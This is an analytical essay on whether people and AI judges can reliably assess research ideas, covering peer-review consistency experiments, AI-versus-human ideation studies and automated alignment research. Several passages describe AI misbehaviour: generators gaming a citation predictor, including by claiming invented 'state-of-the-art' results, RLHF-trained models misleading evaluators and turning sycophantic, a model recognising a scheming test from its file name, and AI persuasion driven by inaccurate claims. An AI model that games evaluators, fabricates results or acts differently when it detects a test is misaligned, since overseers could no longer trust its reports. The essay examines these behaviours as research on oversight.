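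Training a generator against a citation predictor can go wrong in much the same way. Researchers who have done good work can usually describe it in detail, so a predictor trained on published papers may give higher scores for detail. Suppose its score is the sum of an idea's substance and its detail, each out of 10. A good paper with 6 for each scores 12, and a weak one with 3 for each scores 6, so the predictor ranks them correctly. A generator that starts at the weak paper's level could raise its score by improving the substance, but adding detail is much easier. With 3 for substance and 10 for detail, its idea scores 13, which is higher than the good paper's score, although the idea is no better than before.

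An example from Kale and colleagues shows how this might look. The task was to stop people from fooling face-recognition systems with photographs or masks. The original generator described a fairly generic design. The trained generator named its design MAViT, gave abbreviations to several components and stated that it achieved "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built or tested it. Kale and colleagues present the idea as more specific and better suited to the goal, and it may be, but a predictor could also learn to reward invented results. We cannot tell from one example how often this happens.

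Kale and colleagues tried to prevent their generator from exploiting the predictor by training the two on separate sets of papers. This stops the generator from repeating papers that the predictor has memorised, but not from learning which style the predictor scores highly. Both groups also penalised their generators for moving too far from their original behaviour, which limits the exploitation but still leaves the generators rewarded for it. Using different models as evaluators helps only if those models don't give high scores to the same style.

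A proxy can also seem to improve while becoming a worse measure of importance. If many laboratories used the same predictor to choose topics, they would write more papers on those topics and cite one another. The predictor's forecasts would then come true partly because the laboratories had followed them.

### Telling importance from fashion

The most informative papers for testing a measure of importance are those whose early popularity didn't match their later usefulness. Researchers could collect pairs of papers from the 1980s in which one had more citations in its first three years, but the other did more over the next thirty to change textbooks, treatments or the methods of other fields. They would train a model only on texts written before either paper appeared, because the training data of any current model shows which ideas became famous. A model that had only learned to recognize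 what was fashionable would usually choose the paper with more early citations. If the model chose the other paper in well over half the pairs, that would be good evidence that it was measuring something closer to importance.

A funder could test a measure of importance on new ideas by scoring a set of proposals and then using a lottery to fund some with high scores and some with low scores. Ten years later, assessors who did not know the scores would judge the results against goals the funder had written down at the start. Without the lottery, high-scoring proposals might succeed only because they got the money.

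Neither test would show whether a measure still works after somebody has trained a generator on it. To find out, researchers would have to carry out ideas the generator produced before and after training. Yu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they gave ideas from their own generator, CAR, and from AI Scientist-v2 to the same experiment-running program. On eight machine-learning tasks, CAR's results beat those of the other methods in 75% of comparisons, and AI Scientist-v2's did so in 56%. AI judges had rated CAR's ideas as less feasible than AI Scientist-v2's, though the ideas they rated were not the ones tested and were on different topics. For one task, the researchers could not find CAR's proposed mechanism in the saved code, so that result is weak evidence about the idea. The comparison also measured only one narrow kind of usefulness, better scores on machine-learning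 tasks.

These tests all need later events that people can recognise as success. Moral philosophy rarely has such events, and its citations often come from critics who think the paper is wrong. To test a measure of importance there, researchers would have to compare it with what people think of the idea after reading and discussing it, so the test could be no more reliable than their judgements.

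## Whether human judgements are stable

People who train or test an AI judge usually treat experts' ratings as the right answers. This is reasonable only if an expert would give a similar rating a month later, other experts would roughly agree, and the rating helps predict how the idea turns out. Researchers have tested all three conditions, most often in machine learning, where large conferences collect thousands of reviews a year.

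### The same judge a few weeks later

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Each survey contained seven ideas in random order. An AI system had generated six of them to suit the participant's field, and the seventh, a control, came from a recent paper by someone else. The control idea was the same in both surveys, which participants did not know in advance, so any change in its rating had to come from the rater.

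Participants scored each idea on eight criteria, including originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10, producing 7,938 ratings. For the control idea's overall mark, the test-retest reliability was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everybody gave the same mark twice and 0 would mean that the first mark did not help predict the second. About 59% of the variation in the marks persisted from one survey to the next. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.76.

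Even the part that persisted does not depend only on the ideas. The figure is based on one idea per participant, so a lenient person who gave that idea 8 both times looks reliable, even if they would give 8 to almost anything. This makes the figure too high. But the control ideas all came from published papers and were probably of similar quality, so they were harder to tell apart consistently, which makes the figure too low. We can't tell which effect is larger.

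The researchers also calculated how much one person's mark must change before the change is unlikely to be error alone. A single mark was typically off by about 1.6 points. The difference between two marks includes the error in each, so its typical error is √2 times as large, or about 2.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96, to cover 95% of cases, gives 4.4 points. Someone whose mark for an idea rises from 3 to 7 may therefore not have changed their mind.

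The evidence that participants' marks moved in the same direction is weak, although the study's title says that judgement drifts. The first version, with 57 researchers, reportedly found a statistically significant rise of 0.61 points in the average mark for the control idea. In the revised version the rise is 0.44 points, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so it could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on which participants count as outliers. One rule for removing outliers drops three people and makes the rise significant, while another drops one person and reduces it to 0.31. A separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, and their marks rose by only 0.13 on average, which was not significant either.

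Participants were more consistent about what they valued in an idea. Zhang and colleagues estimated each criterion's weight from how well it predicted the overall mark. Applicability and clarity counted most, originality somewhat less, and breaking with an established paradigm hardly at all. None of the weights changed significantly between the surveys, although a study of this size could have missed a modest change.

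Participants were less consistent about whether an idea met their criteria than about which criteria mattered. Clarity was one of the criteria that counted most, but their two ratings of it agreed at only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on originality was higher, at 0.60.

### Whether the AI ideas improved

The Duke researchers also used the surveys to test a common way of improving AI systems. They had generated 100 ideas for each participant and used a program to choose six. For the first survey, they weighted the program's eight criteria as they thought best, with half the weight on originality and breaking with a paradigm. They then fitted the program to the ratings from that survey and used it to choose again from the same 100 ideas.

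The second selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first, which the researchers would probably have reported as an improvement if they had not included a control idea. The control idea's score rose by 0.44 points, even though the idea itself had not improved. After the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the control idea, the AI ideas in the second selection scored 0.16 points lower than those in the first, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

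Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain from tuning was transient, but their data can't show whether there was a gain. The correction relies on each person's two marks for a single control idea, both of which are noisy, and the interval includes real improvements larger than 0.29. Nearly half of the ideas in the second selection had also been in the first. Among the ideas that appeared in only one survey, the rise was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it, and the corrected rise is also too small to distinguish from zero.

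Their practical advice is still sound. Anyone who collects ratings in several rounds should include some of the same ideas, unchanged, in every round. Otherwise they can't tell whether higher ratings come from better ideas or more lenient judges. Several repeated ideas would be much better than one.

### Two committees, one paper

The organisers of the NeurIPS conference have twice measured how far experts agree. In 2014 they gave about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme that year, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

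By 2021 the conference was receiving more than five times as many papers, and its organisers repeated the experiment with 882 of them. The committees did not know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. If they had accepted the same number at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. As in 2014, about half of the papers that one committee accepted (50.6%) were rejected by the other.

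Committees that disagree about only 23% of papers can still disagree about half of the accepted ones because most of their agreement is about rejections. When one committee rejected a paper, the other had only a 14.9% chance of accepting it. The organisers also looked at what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers the conference accepts | Share of all papers | Share of these that the other committee would leave out |
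|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3% | 88.8% |
| All but the doubtful acceptances | 16% | 63.2% |
| All acceptances | 23% | 50.6% |
| Acceptances and near misses | 34% | 42.7% |

Smaller selections overlap less even when committees choose at random, but the committees' advantage over random choice also shrank, from 35% for all acceptances to 8% for the papers chosen for talks or special mention. One committee picked 29 of these papers and the other 25, with 3 in common. Experts seem to agree least about which work is the very best, which is a problem for a mathematician who wants the best five of several hundred manuscripts.

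Some of these disagreements were about borderline papers. If we ignore cases where a committee marked its decision as borderline and a small change would have produced agreement, the committees disagreed about 16.0% of papers instead of 23.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. An editor who sees three reviewers agree therefore can't assume that another three would agree with them.

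Co-authors also disagree about their own papers, which they know far better than any reviewer does. In a survey at the same conference, people who had written several papers together each ranked those papers by scientific contribution. They disagreed about which of two papers was better around a third of the time.

Judging a proposal is even harder, because there are no results to look at. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 79 experts review proposals for research on language models. They split each proposal's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, and checked whether the other group could tell these apart. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of NeurIPS 2021 papers agreed 66.0% of the time. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026),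 in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, used a different measure on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one of two papers, another reviewer agreed 61.0% of the time.

### How far averaging helps

The usual remedy is to average several judges. Suppose that a fraction r of the variation in one judge's scores reflects something that all the judges respond to, and the rest is particular to that judge. Averaging k judges keeps the shared part but divides the individual part by k, because one judge's whims tend to cancel out another's. The reliability of the average is then r/(r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

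kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, three judges have a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56, and ten have a reliability of 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Each additional judge raises reliability by less than the one before.

A value of 0.3 is realistic for conference reviewing. In the 2014 experiment, the two committees' average scores for the same paper correlated at 0.55. If each average came from three reviewers, the formula implies that r was about 0.29. The scores that the 2021 reviewers gave before any discussion give a similar figure.

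Cortes and Lawrence give a higher estimate. They used a statistical model to divide each score into a part shared by all of a paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. With leniency removed, about half of the variation was shared, so r would be 0.5. But scores from two committees of three such reviewers should then correlate at 0.75, and the observed correlation was only 0.55, perhaps because reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and changed their scores to match. If so, agreement within a committee overstates how much the reviewers would have agreed independently.

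The formula also works for one person's repeated ratings. If the Duke participants had averaged their two marks for the control idea, the reliability of their ratings would have risen from 0.59 to about 0.74. But averaging reduces only day-to-day variation, not a lasting bias such as a judge's dislike of a whole subject.

Averaging keeps whatever the judges share, including their mistakes. Suppose that an idea's quality and how fluently its author writes are unrelated, and that each accounts for 15% of the variation in one judge's scores. The other 70% is particular to the judge, so r is again 0.3.

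| Judges | Reliability of the average | Share of variation due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 49% |

A hundred judges would give almost the same verdict as another hundred, but half of what they measured would be prose style. Adding more judges of the same kind can't fix this. An editor would have to find judges who don't care about style, or rewrite all the ideas in the same style before anyone reads them.

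Cortes and Lawrence go further and doubt that consistency is always desirable. If some mistakes are unavoidable, they would prefer committees to make different ones, so that an unusual paper rejected by one can be accepted by another. They found later copies of 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, and 427 of these had appeared elsewhere, some at equally prestigious conferences. The same reasoning counts against giving every journal the same AI reviewer, however consistent, because an author whose paper it misjudged would face the same reviewer at every other journal.

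### Judgements before and after the work

The study by Si and colleagues became well known because its reviewers rated AI-generated proposals more novel than those of human experts (5.64 versus 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 10). The AI proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and were all about ways of prompting language models.

The comparison was somewhat unequal. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them. Each human expert submitted one idea, and 37 of the 49 experts thought of theirs on the spot. On average, the experts placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on, not far above their usual standard. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how novel and exciting they found a proposal, but hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was.

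In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one of these ideas within their preferred topics. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper about the results. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

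| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas' early lead was misleading, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

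Part of the reason is that people who reviewed the proposals tended to assume the methods would work. One wrote that the verdict was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Some AI proposals had included expensive studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. This happened in only six projects, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

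The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because an experiment can't make an idea less new. Perhaps the reviewers could more easily recognise a method as familiar once somebody had built it. Or perhaps disappointing results led them to mark the paper down on everything. In the second round, the overall score was closely related to every other score, which fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, novelty scores partly depend on whether the idea worked.

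The early scores barely predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.32. But each group had only about 20 ideas, so a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.4 to rule out chance. Noise in both sets of scores would also hide part of any real connection.

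The later scores came from people who had seen more evidence, but they were still opinions. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had about seven years later, an imperfect proxy but one the reviewers did not control. Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, scores and citations were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

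They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The evidence points that way, but a correlation of 0.22 is weak, and the figure for accepted papers is probably too low. Those papers had all scored well, and a measure looks less useful within a group it was used to select. Height, for example, is a great advantage in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who is best among professional players because nearly all of them are tall.

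### Authors judging ideas drawn from their own papers

Reviewers often know a topic only in general, so Bao and colleagues went to people who knew the exact question. They used an AI system to extract the puzzle addressed by each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, leaving out the authors' own hypothesis. Language models then proposed hypotheses, and 6,749 authors judged some of those proposed for the puzzles in their own papers, rating how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was and whether they would be willing to adopt it.

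Authors preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. This could be bias, but an author whose paper has already tested and supported a hypothesis also has good reason to think a similar one is true. However, when authors gave two hypotheses the same ratings, they were still more willing to adopt the one that resembled their own, and their knowledge of the results does not so easily explain that.

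When authors decided whether they would adopt a hypothesis, its likelihood of being true counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty. The reviewers in the 2024 study had seemed to care much more about novelty. This may be because they were scoring other people's projects, while the authors were thinking about their own time and money, but the two studies also covered different fields, so we can't be sure. If people do want bold ideas from their colleagues and safe ones for themselves, an idea's score will depend on whether raters are asked about a colleague's project or their own.

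More highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI hypotheses, even though they rated the hypotheses' quality no lower than other scientists did. The effect was strongest in the social sciences. They may have had better ideas of their own, or they may have disliked using a machine's. Bao and colleagues did not follow up the hypotheses, so nobody knows which group made better decisions about adopting them.

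### Names and labels

The clearest evidence that referees' verdicts depend on an author's name comes from a 2022 experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, who asked more than 500 researchers to review the same finance paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only Smith's.

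As Schwitzgebel argues, an author's name can be evidence for a reader who can't check everything. But these reviewers had the whole paper, so the name should have added fairly little evidence. The change from 65% to 23% suggests that they either checked much less than editors hope or gave the name far too much weight.

People also judge a text differently depending on whether they are told a person or a machine wrote it. In 2024 Tiffany Zhu and colleagues asked people to compare passages by humans with passages by language models. People preferred the passage labelled "human", even when the researchers had swapped the labels. In another 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery told some readers that a poem was by a person and others that it was by AI. Readers gave lower ratings when they thought a poem was by AI, but overall they rated the AI poems above poems by famous poets.

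Most participants in these two studies were not experts, and neither study used research papers, so referees might be more or less biased than these participants. An editor could test this by sending identical proposals to two groups of referees and telling only one group that AI had written them.

Si and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by hiding which proposals came from AI. They had a language model rewrite every proposal in one style, and one of the researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts then identified the AI proposals only half the time, no better than guessing. Differences in length are harder to hide without changing the content. The AI proposals averaged about 1,190 words and the human ones about 900, and reviewers may have mistaken the extra detail for extra substance.

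### Ethical advice and the public

Non-experts may also want different things from an idea than experts do. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that in the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

This is good evidence about what the public likes to read, but weaker evidence about which advice was better. A reader with a dilemma may prefer an answer that is thorough, kind and easy to accept, while a moral philosopher may care more about whether it addresses the hardest objection. If philosophers rated the same answers without knowing their source and preferred the columnist's, the two groups might just value different things. Adding more raters from either group would not settle which group a developer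 should listen to.

Philosophers' moral judgements are not very stable either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers two well-known cases. In one, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push somebody in front of it. The order of the cases affected philosophers' verdicts at least as much as other people's. It even affected whether the philosophers later endorsed a general principle distinguishing killing as a means from killing as a side effect.

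In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the wording of a choice between two responses to a disease that threatens 600 people. One response is certain to save 200 of them, which means that 400 will certainly die. People are more likely to choose it when it is described by the number saved than by the number who die. Philosophers were no less prone to this than other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. The effect was no smaller among those who said they were experts on the issue.

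These results cast doubt on the hope that careful reflection will give AI systems a fixed target. The delay in the experiment was short, and philosophers who spent months on the question might do better. But if they adopt a general principle partly because of the order in which they saw two examples, reasoning from it for longer could make an accidental view seem carefully considered.

### What better procedure can repair

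Some of these problems are fairly easy to solve. Editors can hide authors' names and give judges the ideas in different orders. If they think the name is useful evidence, they can ask for a score before and after revealing it, to show how much it mattered. Unchanged control ideas show whether judges have become more generous, and averaging scores reduces the noise. Si's reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal, so ten reviews would take a little over five hours, far less than the 103 hours it took to carry out one proposal.

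Extra judging would still be wasted if the judges were all responding to the wrong thing. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and can afford to carry out 20. Ten judges per proposal would produce a fairly reliable ranking, but if early scores are as poor a guide as they seemed to be in the follow-up study, the top 20 would do little better than 20 chosen by lottery. The funder might learn more by paying for a few days of preliminary work on each proposal and asking judges to score the results. This would not help with ideas whose value takes decades to appear, or with most of moral philosophy.

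An assessor can test whether the wording of a question affects the answer by giving judges different versions. Half of them can read that a policy will save 200 of 600 people, and the other half that 400 of the 600 will die. If both halves give the same verdict, the wording probably isn't responsible for it. If they give opposite verdicts, their average would depend on how many judges read each version and wouldn't represent anyone's considered opinion.

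## Whether people can judge work better than their own

Many plans for assessing AI-generated ideas assume that recognising good work is easier than producing it. The ladder of AI graders depends on this assumption at every rung, as does any journal whose referees review work by systems that reason better than they do. If the assumption is false, people will be worst at recognising the ideas they most need from AI systems.

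### Why checking can be easier than finding

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in a few minutes. Similarly, Lean's kernel could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though it could never find one itself.

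The assumption is strongest in such cases because the work comes with a list of small steps that the checker can do, however clever the author was. Ordinary arguments are harder to check. A reader can reject one after finding a single false step, but has to check every step, including unstated assumptions, before accepting it.

In philosophy the best example is still Derek Parfit. Many people can see that his work is excellent although they couldn't write like him. But today's readers have forty years of other philosophers' replies to Parfit, and some of their confidence comes from those replies. It is also easier to see that he was good than to judge which of two arguments of his standard is better. A weak chess player can tell a grandmaster from a beginner by watching who wins, but usually can't tell which of two grandmaster moves is better. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that at some level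 people may no longer be better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it, though he would be surprised if this happened abruptly. A gradual decline could do as much damage, because nobody would notice when it had gone too far.

### Choosing the highest score

Even an unbiased judge tends to overrate the idea they score highest. Suppose the true quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's errors follow the same curve, independently of quality. An idea's score is its quality plus the judge's error. The best-scored of 100 ideas will score about 3.5 on average. Because quality and error vary equally, on average half of that score is luck, and the idea's true quality is only about 1.8.

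An idea with a quality of 1.8 is better than about 96% of ideas, though the best of the 100 would average 2.5. Using three judges with independent errors would raise the quality of the chosen idea to about 2.2. Judging more ideas would also raise it, so noise alone is no reason to give up on judging.

A blind spot is more serious. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is no better or worse than the rest, except that it contains a fallacy that the judge never notices and that adds 6 points to its score.

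| Ideas compared | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's quality, noise only | Winner's quality, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

If the judge's only flaw is noise, the winner improves as the judge looks at more ideas, but if the judge also has the blind spot, the winner gets worse, because a larger collection is more likely to contain an idea with the fallacy. Adding judges wouldn't help if they all missed the same fallacy. An AI system trained to please the judge could produce such ideas far more often than once in 1,000, much as a generator can learn to exploit a citation predictor.

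### When reviewers miss the same errors

The most detailed case against relying on human review is *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. A leading proposal is to have AI systems do more and more of this research, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could then approve a dangerous system even if no AI system was trying to deceive them.

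Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, it is hard to say exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people rarely get it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. These include deciding whether a test of an AI system's honesty really measures honesty, combining many uncertain studies into a single estimate of risk, and deciding which lines of research are worth pursuing. The last is a judgement of importance and comes up in every field.

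People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to find. One reason is that training on human approval mainly removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of careless errors and 20% of subtle ones, and a system's first hundred papers contain 50 of each. The reviewer catches 55 errors and misses 45. After training, the next hundred papers contain 5 careless errors and still 50 subtle ones. The reviewer now catches about 15 errors, almost three-quarters fewer than before, but misses about 40, only a tenth fewer.

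AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI doing research that writes a test for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model that takes the test may see the file name and behave well. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer used to human work might never think to check for it.

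Some arguments may be beyond any human reviewer because they use unfamiliar concepts or depend on patterns in more data than a person could read. A mathematician who can't follow a proof can ask for a version in Lean, which a computer can check, but proof checking can't establish whether a test of honesty measures honesty.

AI systems that share training data and methods are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose an assessor thinks a system is as likely to be safe as not, and then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰ to 1). If they all depend on one doubtful assumption, the odds may be little higher than the 2 to 1 that a single paper would give.

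AI judges seem to share mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-judge juries formed from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. The top judges shared most of their mistakes, so a majority vote corrected very few of them.

Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors get past reviewers, and they say many of current systems' errors are fairly easy to catch. They also accept that in most fields later work corrects what reviewers miss. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. But in alignment research, a mistaken safety assessment could cause a disaster before anyone noticed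 the mistake.

### Using checkable research to improve the judges

A year earlier, Carlsmith considered a similar plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* and was more hopeful. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a measure, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, people rely on experiments and mathematics, and he thinks their record of telling good work from bad is fairly strong. He thinks their record is much weaker in "conceptual research", which includes philosophy and long-range forecasting, because they can only think and argue.

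He suggests starting with the research that people can check. AI systems could run a huge number of experiments on methods of evaluation, and people could then use the best methods on conceptual research. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance let those readers find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a system's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reproduce those results.

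Carlsmith would also study how the work's author reasons. A detective might believe a suspect's long, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary person would struggle to invent one. The same story from someone far cleverer would be much weaker evidence. Researchers could train a system on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't check.

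His fairly modest goal is for AI systems to do research as well as the best human experts, and experts already recognise good work by their colleagues. But he notes that they usually also know their colleagues are trying to do good research, not just to impress them. He is less confident about work beyond the human level. A large team of average online workers probably couldn't assess a new result in string theory, even if they watched AI systems debate it, and string theorists might be just as unable to assess superhuman work.

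Carlsmith's proposal, like Shulman's plan to trust the reasoner with the best record, depends on skill carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them. A method that helps readers find planted mistakes may not help them find mistakes that nobody has thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues, who recommend many of the same experiments, point out that if nobody can evaluate performance on a task, nobody can directly measure how well a skill transfers to it.

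### Training on human approval

Developers usually train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. They asked a small model two-choice questions about long stories. Human evaluators then had three minutes to read the model's answer and argument, consult the story and decide which answer was right.

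Training the model made people approve its answers more often but barely made the answers more accurate. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a separate experiment on programs, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, that share rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model's programs were also harder to read.

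Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training on stories. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the language model couldn't have worked out the answer. The model that predicted the ratings never saw the stories. The language model could therefore learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

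They tested only one of the three versions of the experiment and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They also accept that training on approval can encourage systems to mislead people. Their work makes the original experiment poor evidence about ordinary training, but it also suggests that a system is more likely to learn to persuade when training doesn't reward accuracy. Accuracy could easily go unrewarded on questions where the rater can't tell which answer is right.

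Other research supports the same conclusion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also made vague, unsupported and misleading statements more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a small bias can grow. If people give slightly higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model that predicts ratings may learn to rate agreement highly, and further training can then make the language model agree with people even when they are wrong.

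### Persuasion and accuracy

The judges in those experiments were at least trying to find the right answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) instead studied how well AI systems can change people's opinions. In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

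Most of this advantage seems to have come from speed and length. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to short messages at human speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. With these limits, they also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

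Participants tended to be persuaded more when their partner made more claims, whether or not the claims were accurate. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

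These participants weren't experts, and nobody had asked them to check anything. A referee with a week and a library should do better, but one with hundreds of manuscripts to judge may have only a few minutes for each. A long list of specific claims could then make a weak manuscript look thorough. Editors could reduce this risk by limiting submission length and asking authors to identify the few claims their conclusion depends on.

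### Debates and written criticism

A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when somebody points it out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems debate a question while a person decides which one is right. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

The newest experiment with human judges offers some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, each with one true and one false answer. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among participants who instead questioned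 a single AI adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still a low score. With about a hundred people in each group, the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance. The better evidence is that people changed their minds in the right direction after a debate. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were also more reliable, with 75% of them right, but only about a quarter of the judges were that confident.

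Combining judges' answers helped when they voted separately. After a debate, votes weighted by each person's confidence gave the right answer 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8%. Having people discuss the question after a debate did not help. Discussion made answers worse when the judges were three copies of one AI model that had to agree on an answer. Panels in which two of the three began with the right general belief fell from 92.6% correct to 81.9%. An editor who wants several opinions should probably collect them before the referees talk to each other.

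Debate was also less useful to AI judges working alone. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from the debates than people did.

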